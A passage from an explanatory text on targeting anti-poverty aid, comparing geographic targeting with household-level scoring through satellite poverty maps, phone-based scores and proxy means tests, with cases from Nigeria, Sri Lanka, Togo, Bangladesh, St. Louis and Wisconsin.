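Here *p* is an area's population share, μ*c* is its average, σ*c*² is its internal variance, and μ is the overall average. The first sum is the inequality between areas and the second is the inequality within them. In the example they are 100 and 400, so a fifth of the variation is between villages, about the same share as in rural Bangladesh. A rule that pays everyone in an area the same amount can respond only to the inequality between areas.

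Targeting by area can produce large errors even when every area's score is exact. In Bangladesh as a whole, 26 percent of the variation in household consumption lies between areas. At that share, if household consumption and area averages both followed bell curves, a programme that paid the poorest areas until it had covered 20 percent of the population would miss about 56 percent of the poorest fifth.

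Drawing smaller areas helps because it turns some of the inequality within areas into inequality between them. Splitting areas can never reduce the part of inequality that lies between areas. If the two families in each village lived in separate hamlets, and officials scored the hamlets, the programme could reach both poor families and nobody else.

Elbers and colleagues measured this gain in Ecuador, Madagascar and Cambodia. They first gave everyone in each country the same small payment and recorded how much it reduced the squared poverty gap, which squares each poor person's shortfall so that the poorest count most. They then calculated how much the optimal rule would have to spend to achieve the same reduction when applied to successively smaller areas.

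| Areas the programme chose between | Rural Ecuador | Madagascar | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same payment to everyone) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest (provinces in Cambodia) | 76.0 | 60.7 | 54.5 |
| Middle (districts in Cambodia) | 66.7 | 46.4 | 41.4 |
| Smallest (communes in Cambodia) | 58.4 | 37.6 | 30.8 |

*Cost as a percentage of the uniform payment's budget*

Targeting Cambodia's 1,594 communes instead of its 24 provinces cut the cost from 54.5 to 30.8 percent of the budget for a uniform transfer. Douidich, Ezzrari and Lanjouw likewise found in *Simulating the impact of geographic targeting on poverty alleviation in Morocco* that paying poor localities reduced poverty more than a uniform transfer.

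The simple rule did nearly as well as the optimal one at commune level, but in rural Ecuador, applying it to whole provinces did slightly worse than paying everyone. Elbers and colleagues defined the poorest 20 percent as poor and assumed a modest budget. Choosing areas has less of an advantage when more people are poor or there is more money to distribute. Their estimates also leave out administrative costs, which may well be higher for 1,594 communes than for 24 provinces.

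Considerable inequality remained within the communes. In another simulation, the Cambodian budget was just large enough to end poverty if the government could see every household's consumption. Dividing it optimally among communes reduced the squared poverty gap by only 49 percent, and 62.5 percent of the money went to people who weren't poor. In the three countries where the researchers compared inequality across communities, including Ecuador and Madagascar, the typical level was highest in the poorest fifth of communities.

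### Maps from satellite images

Researchers can map poverty from satellite images without a census. They match each place in a household survey to images of it, train a model to predict wealth from the images, and apply the model to places that nobody surveyed. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to estimate wealth in 135 countries, in grid squares 2.4 km across.

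A neural network first reduces each image to a list of numbers that describe visual patterns. The researchers add other information about the location, such as mobile phone connectivity. They then fit a large set of decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. To score a ward or district, they average the scores of its squares, weighted by estimated population. For privacy, they leave out squares with fewer than ten inhabitants.

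Unlike the census method, this method never makes predictions about individual households. Its models usually predict asset ownership, because that is what the DHS records, while the classical maps estimate consumption.

Early models predicted poorly outside the country where they were trained. The Center for Global Development pointed out that a model trained in Malawi explained only 19 percent of the variation when researchers applied it to Nigeria, and that the figure was about 10 percent among poorer places across all the countries. Recent models do better. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It explained 75 percent of the variation in places held out from training, near the top of the range in eight recent papers.

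The estimates for individual neighbourhoods were still imprecise. On an asset index from 0 to 100, the interval with a 90 percent chance of containing a neighbourhood's true value was typically 29 points wide. For an average neighbourhood, that interval runs from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

Researchers disagree about how satellite maps compare with older methods, partly because they use different benchmarks. Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) tested estimates built from surveys and public geographic data against full censuses in four countries, and found that three machine-learning methods all beat the traditional linear model. The usual check is weaker because it compares a map with survey estimates for small areas, which may be far off. Corral, Henderson and Segovia showed in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine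 Learning* that this check can favour the wrong map. They found that machine learning could rival the traditional maps, but that maps relying on public geographic data matched true poverty rates poorly and were no better at selecting areas.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Merfeld and Newhouse compared statistical methods using the same geographic data, whereas Corral and colleagues also asked how much is lost without household-level census data. *How Accurate Is a Poverty Map Based on Remote Sensing Data?*, by van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, compares a poverty map of Malawi built with census data to one built with satellite data. Both maps showed the same broad geography of poverty, but their estimates differed markedly for some places. A country with a recent census therefore has little reason to replace it with satellite images, but Nigeria did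 not have a recent census in 2020.

### Choosing wards in Nigeria

When COVID-19 arrived, Nigeria had no comprehensive register of poor households and could not send surveyors door to door. Its best poverty data was broken down only by state, and the 37 states are subdivided into 774 local government areas and 8,808 wards. The government was working with the World Bank on emergency cash transfers and asked for help choosing where to send them. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) report the resulting analysis in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*.

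Smythe and Blumenstock compared two ways of ranking wards. One used the 2.4 km satellite map. The other, the survey benchmark, used the 2018 DHS, which covered 40,427 households but only 13.8 percent of wards. For the other wards, the benchmark used the average of the surrounding local government area or state. They tested both rankings against a survey of 22,110 households that neither ranking had used. They assumed that every household in a selected ward would receive the same payment, as the government originally intended.

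The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many poor households a programme reaches, and how many non-poor households it also pays, as it adds wards from the poorest upwards. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poor household lives in a ward ranked as poorer than that of a randomly chosen non-poor household, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

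The satellite map scored 0.87 and the survey benchmark 0.81. The benchmark also scored 0.87 in the wards where the DHS had interviewed people, so the satellite map's advantage came from covering the whole country, not from measuring individual wards better.

The best possible map scored 0.93, because even the poorest wards have some better-off residents. This score is probably a little too high. Smythe and Blumenstock ranked the wards using the same households they used to judge the ranking. Surveyors had interviewed only about 11 households in the average ward they visited, so a ward could rank as poor because they happened to meet poor people there.

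The next table shows how much of the money would reach the intended people if the programme could cover a tenth of them. "Poor" means roughly the bottom 40 percent of households by assets, and "extreme poor" the bottom 8 percent.

| Areas selected | Poor, satellite map (%) | Poor, survey (%) | Extreme poor, satellite map (%) | Extreme poor, survey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 68 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
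| Local government areas | 86 | 82 | 39 | 30 |
| Wards | 92 | 79 | 41 | 31 |

Accuracy rose at each step to smaller areas with the satellite map, but with the survey, the share reaching the poor rose slightly and then fell back because most wards had no data of their own. So the gain from smaller areas that Elbers and colleagues found depends on having real information about those areas.

Results for the extreme poor were much weaker. Even with the satellite map, only 41 percent of the money went to them, although this was a large improvement on the roughly 8 percent they would have received if people had been paid at random. The AUC of 0.86 barely reflects this weakness because it does not depend on how rare the extreme poor are. Targeting by ward is limited because the extreme poor live throughout the country, and choosing wards cannot separate them from their neighbours.

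The size of the programme limited the benefit too. With payments for 7.3 million people, enough for a tenth of Nigeria's poor, the satellite map would have reached 6.75 million poor people, compared with 5.79 million under the survey benchmark. It would have cut the number of non-poor recipients by 62 percent, from 1.56 million to 0.6 million, but exclusion error only from 92 to 91 percent.

Under every map, some groups received less than their share. Igbo speakers and households headed by women received too little relative to their poverty, and Hausa speakers received too much. This happened even under the best possible ranking, probably because these groups are concentrated in different places. The satellite map was also less accurate in very remote areas.

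The government adopted the satellite map for a cash transfer to the urban poor. Payments began in January 2021, with a planned total of one million recipients. The figures above come from simulations, so they measure how well the map ranked wards, not who received the money.

### Whether a good correlation means good decisions

Researchers tend to report how closely a map's estimates track a reference measure across all areas, but the people running a programme need to know specifically which areas fall below its cutoff. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in Sri Lanka in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*. They used mobile phone and satellite data to rank 13,985 of the country's smallest administrative divisions, and their reference measure was an index of household assets from the 2012 census.

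The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.85. If a programme selected the quarter of divisions that the model ranked poorest, it would include 83 percent of the actual poorest quarter, compared with 45 percent if it ranked divisions by how dark they were at night. The model did much worse at a tighter cutoff, where a version that also used features from raw satellite images identified only 55 percent of the 100 poorest divisions.

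Performance also varied by region. When Algama and colleagues left a province out of the training data and tested the model there, it identified 94 percent of the poorest quarter in Western Province but only 46 percent in Northern Province, which had been through a civil war. Errors were about 11 percent larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours, a group that includes poor pockets in prosperous districts. Adding information about how each division's satellite data differed from its surroundings barely helped.

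The reference measure was a larger problem. Algama and colleagues compared the asset index with an official estimate of consumption poverty across 331 larger divisions. The 25 poorest divisions by assets included only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption, so a model that reproduced the asset index perfectly would still miss eight. All 1,925 small divisions labelled poor for training, based on the index, were rural, so the model had no example of a poor urban neighbourhood. The Nigerian study also defined poverty by assets, so despite its high scores, there is the same uncertainty about who is short of money to live on.

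A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a programme will choose the right places. Pettersson and colleagues reached a similar view from their African data. When they used a cutoff of 20 on the asset index and treated each estimate as exact, they misclassified 20 percent of the poor neighbourhoods and 13 percent of the others. They propose letting the model leave some neighbourhoods unclassified. When they capped both error rates at 5 percent, it could classify 69 percent of neighbourhoods.

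Under their payment rule, the government pays neighbourhoods that are clearly poor, does not pay those that clearly are not, and surveys many of the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, the rule delivered more money per eligible recipient than either surveying every neighbourhood or paying everyone. The cap on wrongful exclusion holds only on average, and only if the survey used to calibrate the model resembles the places where the government applies the model. General methods for calculating reliable margins of error for machine-learning estimates of small areas are still less developed, according to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026).

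### Old censuses and people who move

Most countries that hold a census do so every five or ten years at best, and the classical method treats the old answers as current. Acero and colleagues worked out the bias this causes in area averages, which equals the change in each trait multiplied by its weight. Suppose a motorbike has a weight of 0.30, as in the invented formula, and the share of a village's households owning one has risen from 10 to 40 percent since the census. The map will underestimate average log consumption by 0.09, or about 9 percent. Standard errors calculated from the same old census don't account for this bias, so the estimate will look more reliable than it is.

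An outdated census can rank villages wrongly only if they have changed unevenly since it was taken, for example because one got a road and another lost its harvest. Acero and colleagues suggest replacing the old census with a large recent survey that records the same traits. In their simulations, this worked clearly better than using the old census and came close to the results from an accurate one. They used the method to estimate poverty in Colombia by department and ethnicity.

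Migration can make an old census almost useless. Angola went 44 years between censuses, while its population grew from 5.6 million to 24.3 million and a civil war displaced millions of people, according to a commentary on *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean and colleagues, 2016). Newer satellite images can show where settlements have grown, but a model trained on an old survey may misjudge wealth from them. Old population counts also distort a ward's score by giving too much weight to squares that people have left.

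Even an up-to-date map attaches the score to the place, so people lose it when they leave. If the lorry driver's family moves to a better-off district to look for work, it loses its food ration without becoming any less poor, and whoever buys the brick house becomes eligible.

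## When scoring places reaches more people in need

Despite its errors, geographic targeting can reach more poor people than a household test on the same budget, because household tests cost money to run and also produce errors.

Two invented villages, A and B, have 100 households each. In A, 60 households are poor, and in B, 20 are. The government can afford 100 grants. If it pays every household in A, it reaches 60 poor households and misses all 20 in B.

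Suppose the government instead tests all 200 households, which costs as much as 20 grants. The test passes 70 percent of poor households and 20 percent of the rest, so the remaining 80 grants go to 56 poor households and 24 others. The test misses 18 poor households in A and 6 in B. Testing reaches four fewer poor households than paying A does. Its inclusion error is still lower, at 30 percent against 40, because inclusion error doesn't include the money spent on testing.

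A cheaper test wouldn't help much. Even if it were free, the government would have only 20 grants left after paying everyone who passed. If it gave these out by lottery among the 120 households that failed, 24 of which are poor, it would reach four more poor households on average. That would bring the total to 60 poor households, the same number it would reach by paying A.

Now suppose B has 40 poor households instead of 20. Paying A still reaches 60 poor households. The test passes 70 poor households and 20 others, so 90 households qualify for 80 grants. A random draw among them reaches about 62 poor households, slightly more than paying A does.

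| Poor households in B | Poor reached by paying all of A | Exclusion error (%) | Poor reached by the test | Exclusion error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 25 | 56 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 62 | 38 |

The test and village A are the same in both rows. Living in A is good evidence of poverty when A has three times as many poor households as B, but weaker evidence when B is nearly as poor.

### Inequality, budget and the price of prediction

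*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) presents a general model of this kind of comparison, with *M* units, such as villages or schools, and *N* people in each. Each person's welfare is between 0 and 1. A treatment, such as a grant, costs *c* and raises a person's welfare by δ, but never above 1. If δ is 0.3, someone at 0.5 rises to 0.8, while someone at 0.9 gains only 0.1. People above 1 − δ are the well-off, and part of their treatment is wasted.

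A planner with budget *B* wants the largest total gain and can spend the money in two ways. In individual-level allocation, the planner pays a price *p* for predictions of everyone's welfare, then treats people in order, starting with those whose predicted welfare is lowest. Shirali and colleagues' main results hold even if these predictions are perfect, an assumption that favors this method.

In unit-level allocation, the planner ranks units by ρ, the share of their members who are well-off, and treats the units with the smallest shares first. Staff in each chosen unit then try to leave out the best-off fraction *q* of its members, and *q*′ measures their mistakes. In a unit of 100 people with *q* = 0.25 and *q*′ = 0.1, 75 people receive the treatment, and at most 10 of them belong to the best-off 25.

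The simplest case has no local selection, so everyone in a chosen unit receives the treatment. Suppose the well-off shares of the units lie at even intervals between ρ̄(1 − *g*) and ρ̄(1 + *g*), where ρ̄ is the average share and *g* measures how unequal the units are. If *C* is the cost of treating the whole population, the value of unit-level allocation satisfies

$$V_{\text{unit}} \;\ge\; B\,\frac{\delta}{c}\Big(\underbrace{1-\bar\rho}_{\text{random targeting}} \;+\; \underbrace{g\,\bar\rho\,(1-B/C)}_{\text{gain from inequality}}\Big)$$

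The factor δ/*c* is the most that a unit of money can achieve. The first term in the brackets is what the planner would get by choosing units at random. The second is the extra gain from choosing the worst-off units. This gain grows with inequality and shrinks as the budget rises, because a larger budget must also cover better-off units. The expression is a lower bound because it ignores the partial gains of well-off people.

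In the two-village example, 60 percent of households are not poor, so 100 grants to random households would reach 40 poor ones. Choosing A adds 20. When B has 40 poor households, random grants would reach 50 and choosing A adds 10. (The factor 1 − *B*/*C* is an approximation for many units, and with one village out of two its exact value is 1.)

Individual-level allocation can achieve at most *B*(δ/*c*)(1 − *p*/*B*), since the money spent on prediction treats nobody. Choosing units is therefore at least as good whenever

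$$\frac{p}{B} \;\ge\; \bar\rho\,\big(1-g\,(1-B/C)\big)$$

If there are many villages, 60 percent of people are well-off and *g* is one third, this condition holds only when prediction costs at least 42 percent of a budget that covers a tenth of the population, or 50 percent of one that covers half. The test in the two villages cost much less, 20 percent of the budget, and did worse than scoring places because it made mistakes. A perfect test at the same cost would have reached all 80 poor households.

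Local selection makes the model's results much stronger than this. If a unit's well-off share is no larger than *q* and the staff make no mistakes, everyone they treat gains the full δ. Unit-level allocation then does as well as perfect prediction, so it is the better choice if prediction costs anything. In village A, local leaders could identify the 40 households that are not poor and give 60 grants only to poor families.

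### Whether the conditions are "and" or "or"

Shirali and colleagues have published two versions of their conclusion. On the conference website, they wrote that prediction does better only when inequality between units is low *or* the budget is high. In the preprint and the published proceedings, they wrote *and* instead of *or*. Under the "and" version, a government with a small budget should never use individual scores, even when inequality between units is low.

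Their main theorem gives conditions under which choosing units reaches more people in need than choosing individuals, for every distribution of welfare consistent with the share of well-off people in each unit. It measures inequality between units with a Gini index of those shares, which is 0 when all units have the same share and highest when every unit has either only well-off people or none.

| Inequality between units | Budget, compared with treating everyone | Prediction is cheap | Prediction takes a large share of the budget |
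|---|---|---|---|
| High | Anything but very large | Units win or come close | Units win |
| Medium | Moderate | Units win or come close | Units win |
| Medium | Large | Open | Units win |
| Low | Any | Open | Units win |

If prediction costs little, scoring individuals may work better than scoring places when inequality is low, whatever the budget, or when the budget is large enough to treat much of the population. The condition "low inequality or a high budget" is therefore correct if "high" is measured against the cost of treating everyone. The version with "and" makes sense only if "high" is measured against the cost of prediction, because a budget that prediction would mostly use up favours scoring places even when inequality is low. Shirali and colleagues use both measures in the chart that summarises their results, which is probably why there are two versions.

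"Open" in the table means only that the theorem gives no guarantee for units. It does not show that individual scoring wins there.

The theorem's thresholds for inequality are also demanding. If 60 percent of people are well-off and local staff leave out the best-off 30 percent, "medium" inequality begins at 71 percent of the maximum Gini and "high" at 93 percent, which is close to complete segregation. If the staff can leave out the best-off 50 percent, the thresholds fall to 33 and 83 percent. The case for scoring places therefore depends heavily on how well local staff can leave out better-off people.

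Shirali and colleagues applied the model to American school districts, using household income as a proxy for welfare. They assumed that prediction took 20 percent of the budget, that the budget covered half of the districts, and that staff could leave out the best-off 30 percent almost without error. Choosing districts did better than scoring individuals in eight districts around Los Angeles and in a group in New York State, but scoring individuals did better in Utah. The Gini index for the New York districts was almost twice that for Los Angeles and four times that for Utah. This ordering fits the theory, although the assumption of near-perfect local selection favored choosing districts in all three places.

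The model also assumes that everyone below the cap gains the same amount, so reaching the very poorest counts no more than reaching anyone else below it. When Shirali and colleagues let the poorest gain more, individual scoring improved, and they got results similar to their original ones only by limiting how sharply the gain could vary with welfare. They also assumed at first that the planner knows the share of well-off people in each unit at no cost, but later showed that estimating these averages can cost very little when there are many units. The Nigerian and Sri Lankan maps show that inexpensive estimates of averages can still rank some places in the wrong order.

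### Evictions in St. Louis

In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) object to two of the model's assumptions. The first is that travel costs nothing, so treating ten people in one street costs the same as treating ten scattered across a city. This makes individual targeting look cheaper than it is. The second is that staff can avoid treating the well-off, which favours unit-level allocation by building in a form of individual targeting. Teachers may well know which of their pupils need no help, but a caseworker visiting an unfamiliar street does not.

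Mashiat and colleagues studied that caseworker's problem. In St. Louis, Missouri, outreach workers visit rental properties to tell tenants about help that could prevent an eviction. The researchers set the cost of going to another property in the same neighbourhood at 1 and tried costs from 3 to 50 for crossing to a different neighbourhood. They compared three plans with the same budget:

- visit every property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions, then move to the next neighbourhood;
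- work through the neighbourhoods in order, but visit only properties that a statistical model marks as high-risk;
- visit the properties with the highest predicted risk first, wherever they are.

The data included court records and risk scores for almost 27,000 properties in St. Louis City and the surrounding County, which are separate jurisdictions. The model marked 8.5 percent of properties as high-risk. In the County, about 25 percent of the high-risk properties had an eviction in the three months from November 2022, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. In the City, the figures were 7.8 and 0.8 percent.

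Both individual plans reached substantially more evictions in nearly every setting. The one exception was in the County, when the budget was low, crossing to another neighbourhood cost 50 times as much as visiting next door, and workers had to visit properties in strict order of risk. Visiting only the high-risk properties in each neighbourhood still reached more evictions there because it required far less travel.

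With a budget large enough to visit every property in three County neighbourhoods, and a crossing cost of 3, individual targeting would have prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting whole neighbourhoods. Both totals assume that a visit reduces the chance of eviction by 30 percent. If the true effect is smaller, both shrink by the same proportion. The budget covered only the visits, so the risk scores were free. This gives individual targeting an advantage it lacks in Shirali and colleagues' setting, though perhaps a realistic one, because a model that uses existing court records costs little to run on another thousand addresses.

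Targeting neighbourhoods did worse in St. Louis in large part because high-risk properties are rare there. The city is one of the most segregated in the United States, and Shirali and colleagues' equation does favour neighbourhoods more when they are more unequal, but that gain is limited. A random visit finds a high-risk property 8.5 percent of the time. Inequality can at most double this to 17 percent, and only if neighbourhoods' rates of high-risk properties are spread evenly over the widest possible range and visits to low-risk properties achieve nothing. Even then, a perfect risk score would beat visiting whole neighbourhoods unless it used 83 percent of the budget. The two studies therefore largely agree when there is no local selection.

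The same arithmetic applies to poverty. In most poor countries a large part of the population is poor, so paying everyone in a village wastes less than visiting every home in a neighbourhood to prevent a few evictions. Paying everyone wastes much more when a programme is meant only for the destitute, as the Nigerian ward simulations showed.

The two papers' Gini indices are easy to confuse because they respond to mixing in opposite ways. Shirali and colleagues' index falls to zero as rich and poor people mix, because the units become alike. Mashiat and colleagues' index rises in their simulations as they mix high-risk properties across neighbourhoods. Their value of 0.96 for St. Louis City therefore does not indicate extreme inequality between neighbourhoods in Shirali and colleagues' sense. By that measure, the City's index could not exceed 0.07, because about 93 percent of its properties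 are at low risk.

Mashiat and colleagues also simulated how mixed a city's high- and low-risk properties must be before individual targeting does clearly better than visiting whole neighbourhoods. They started with an imaginary city where the riskiest properties were all in one neighbourhood, the next riskiest in another, and so on. They then shuffled the properties to a degree set by a parameter between 0 (no shuffling) and 1 (a random order). Visiting whole neighbourhoods did almost as well as individual targeting over most of this range and fell behind only near 1. They fitted the parameter to St. Louis, got values from 0.987 to 0.999, and concluded that even a segregated city is mixed enough for individual targeting to do better.

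This step is less convincing than the rest because the simulated city had only 600 properties, while the fitted versions of the City and County had 6,200 and 4,300. A parameter of 0.998 typically moves a property several hundred places in the order, which scrambles much of a list of 600 but shifts a property by only a few neighbourhoods in a list of 6,200. The comparison on actual court records is better evidence because it does not depend on the simulation.

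### Togo before and after choosing the poorest cantons

Togo provides a practical test of the theory. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people about $10 every two weeks through their phones. The government had no registry of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth or poverty. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government extend the programme to rural areas and then evaluated the result in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

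The government first picked the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas, with the help of the satellite map by Chi and colleagues. The programme had enough money to pay 29 percent of the people who registered there, so it ranked them by a score computed from their phone use. To develop the score, researchers interviewed a sample of subscribers and matched their answers to the operators' records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict how poor each person was from roughly a thousand measures of phone use. The method works like a proxy means test, but it predicts poverty from phone use instead of from things like roofs and motorbikes.

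Aiken and colleagues asked how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss, first among subscribers in the 100 cantons and then in a hypothetical national programme.

| Selection method | Exclusion error in the 100 poorest cantons (%) | Exclusion error nationwide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-based score | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61 | 55 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
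| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59 | 48 |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68 | 60 |
| Ideal proxy means test | not available | 37 |
| Random choice | 70 | 71 |

Nationwide, choosing cantons missed only slightly more poor people than the phone score, which rates each subscriber. Choosing all farm workers, which judges people as a group by occupation, did slightly better than the phone score, but the differences among the three methods are too small to mean much. Within the 100 poorest cantons, the phone score did better than choosing cantons by 14 percentage points and better than choosing prefectures (the next larger areas) by 8.

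Shirali and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. The government had already removed the better-off cantons, so the remaining ones differed less from each other, and knowing where someone lived was less informative. The phone score's lead also grew when Aiken and colleagues restricted the national survey to rural households.

The two columns use different measures of poverty, however. The nationwide test used household consumption, which interviewers recorded in person in 2018 and 2019. The test in the 100 cantons used a phone survey from September 2020, which could not measure consumption, so "poor" there means a low score on a proxy means test. That formula explained only 48 percent of the variation in consumption. Aiken and colleagues repeated the national test using the formula instead of consumption to measure poverty. Every method looked more accurate, but the phone score's position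 relative to the others changed little, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the pattern.

Using the proxy means test as the yardstick may explain why prefectures unexpectedly did better than the smaller cantons in the first column. Prefecture was one of the traits in the test, so ranking people by prefecture reproduced part of the yardstick. The canton estimates were also noisier because they came from satellite images.

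The phone score also partly reflects location. Aiken and colleagues built a version that used only the prefectures where people made their calls. Its predictions correlated at 0.42 with consumption nationwide, compared with 0.46 for the full score. In the 100 cantons, the correlations with the proxy means test were 0.35 for the location-only version and 0.41 for the full score. A large part of the score's accuracy therefore came from location, which helps to explain why a canton map performed almost as well nationwide.

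An up-to-date proxy means test would have done much better than both, with an exclusion error of 37 percent. That figure is a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, leaving no time for it to go out of date. To use one, Togo would also have needed to visit every household during a pandemic.

Old data could erase most of the phone score's 8-percentage-point lead over targeting by prefecture. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records about 18 months out of date, the score identified a smaller share of the poorest 29 percent, a drop of 5 to 7 percentage points. Phone habits change, some people had become poorer or richer, and 21 percent of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

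Waiting for fresher data also has drawbacks. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) modelled a planner who learns more about each person over time, while the people at greatest risk suffer the harm the planner wants to prevent. Predictions about individuals improve, but the people who remain are harder to rank, so the programme's benefit can fall. Waiting is least attractive when risks are very unequal.

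All of these comparisons cover only people with phones. In the 2018–2019 survey, 33 percent of rural women and 71 percent of rural men owned one. Applicants also had to be registered voters, know about the programme and complete a form by phone. Around 40 percent of eligible voters tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded. If the programme had chosen whole cantons but kept the same application process, it would still have missed the many poor Togolese who never completed an application.

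### What screening costs

The researchers in Togo compared accuracy, but the two-village example depends on what accuracy costs. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) calculated what the methods cost using a programme in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly and the government gave about $300 each to 22,000 households there. The researchers listed 106,000 households and measured the consumption of about 5,000 to see which methods would find the poorest 21 percent.

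A proxy means test found 52 percent of them, a phone-based score 32 percent and village meetings 26 percent. Choosing places found 24 percent, barely more than the 21 percent a lottery would find. Using villages or neighbourhoods instead of larger areas made no difference. The study area was small and fairly uniform, so there was little inequality between places. In Shirali and colleagues' model, the case for choosing places is weakest under these conditions.

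The proxy means test cost $1.25 per household interviewed, unusually low compared with the median of $4 in published studies. Adding another household to the phone-based score cost almost nothing. Both methods needed the consumption survey, which cost $46,600. With a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households to screen, the proxy means test would leave enough for grants of $229, compared with $236 for the phone score.

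Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues then calculated how much good each programme would do, counting an extra dollar as worth more to a poorer household. They repeated the exercise for Togo with the same budget, 207,000 households to screen and grants for 29 percent of them.

| Selection method | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| Phone-based score | 45.1 | 68.1 |
| Village meetings | 38.8 | not tested |
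| Poorest cantons | not tested | 61.8 |
| Poorest prefectures | not tested | 57.8 |
| Random choice | 32.6 | 34.9 |

*Welfare gain as a percentage of what free and perfect selection would achieve*

In Bangladesh the household test was worth its cost. In Togo the phone score did better, partly because the same budget had to cover screening twice as many households and partly because the score was more accurate there. Choosing cantons came within four points of the proxy means test.

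The Togo comparison probably overstates how well the proxy means test performs. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues put the cost of interviewing a household in Togo at $4, but their screening total of $311,650 matches the Bangladeshi price of $1.25. At that price, 207,000 interviews cost $258,750, and the consumption survey, training and equipment account for the remaining $52,900. At $4 per interview, the average grant would fall from $78 to about $69, which could be enough to make the household test perform worse than the canton map as well.

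The budget per household screened matters most. When interviews cost $4 each, the phone score did more good than a proxy means test if the programme had less than $15 per household in Bangladesh, or less than $51 in Togo. Among 95 countries with data on their cash assistance budgets, 66 spend more than $51 per household, so the proxy means test would be better on either estimate. The phone score would be better in the ten that spend less than $15. For the other 19, the better choice depends on whether they resemble Togo or Bangladesh.

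A poverty map, like the phone score, costs almost nothing for each additional household, so it should also be a better choice than interviews when the budget is small. But the Bangladeshi result suggests that a cheap map is not good value if the places hardly differ in poverty.

These figures describe a single round of payments. A programme that runs for several years can spread out the cost of its interviews, which helps the proxy means test, but the interview data go out of date. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy a year. Their cost figures leave out the time that households spend answering questions, which would add about 9 percent to the cost of the interviews.

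The value of better information also depends on what the government wants to achieve. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a programme in Ethiopia that could spend money either on interviewing more households or on paying more of them. An interview cost $13 and a grant $100, both adjusted for local prices. If the aim was to reach as many people below the poverty line as possible, a programme that had interviewed 20 percent of households and paid 5 percent of them had divided its money about right, and it should expand interviews and grants together. If the aim gave extra weight to the poorest, the same programme should have moved money from grants to interviews.

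The two-village example and the equation for unit-level allocation both count every poor household equally. A government that cares most about the destitute has more reason to pay for individual scores than either suggests.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin's schools

Schools come closest to Shirali and colleagues' picture of a unit whose staff already know its members. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to predict who would leave school without graduating. Shirali and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Perdomo and colleagues found little improvement from using the scores to direct help to individual pupils, even though the predictions were accurate. According to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' summary, such a system could deliver much of its value without predicting individual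 risk.

One reason is that the scores drew on information about the pupils' schools and districts, much as the Togolese phone scores drew on location. If a child's risk of dropping out depends mostly on which school they attend, sending money to the schools with the highest dropout rates will reach many of the children the scores would pick out.

Teachers' own knowledge may be another reason. Shirali and colleagues cite a separate trial by Mac Iver and colleagues (2019), which found no significant effect from a ninth-grade warning system. Mac Iver and colleagues attribute this to the comparison schools already doing much the same thing without the system. That supports the assumption that staff can pick out the right pupils, at least where they see them every day.

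The Wisconsin evidence has another possible explanation, unrelated to whether the scores target schools or pupils. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what they did. A pupil with an accurate high-risk score may have received no extra help. In that case, attaching the warning to a school instead of a pupil would not have kept more pupils in class either, unless money or staff came with it.

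## Latin American cash transfers that select places and then households

Many Latin American programmes score places first and then assess the households in them. In *Targeting outcomes, redux*, Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott (2002) collected results for 111 anti-poverty programmes in 47 countries and found that the average programme used just over two selection methods. The median programme gave its target group 25 percent more than an equal share of the money, but over a quarter gave it less than an equal share. The choice of method explained only 20 percent of the variation in results, so two programmes with the same design on paper could perform very differently.

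### Mexico's PROGRESA

Mexico launched PROGRESA in 1997. It paid poor rural families on condition that their children went to school and the family visited a clinic regularly. Local politics had influenced an earlier anti-poverty programme, so officials in Mexico City chose recipients by statistical rules. Skoufias, Davis and de la Vega (2001) describe and test these rules in *Targeting the Poor in Mexico*.

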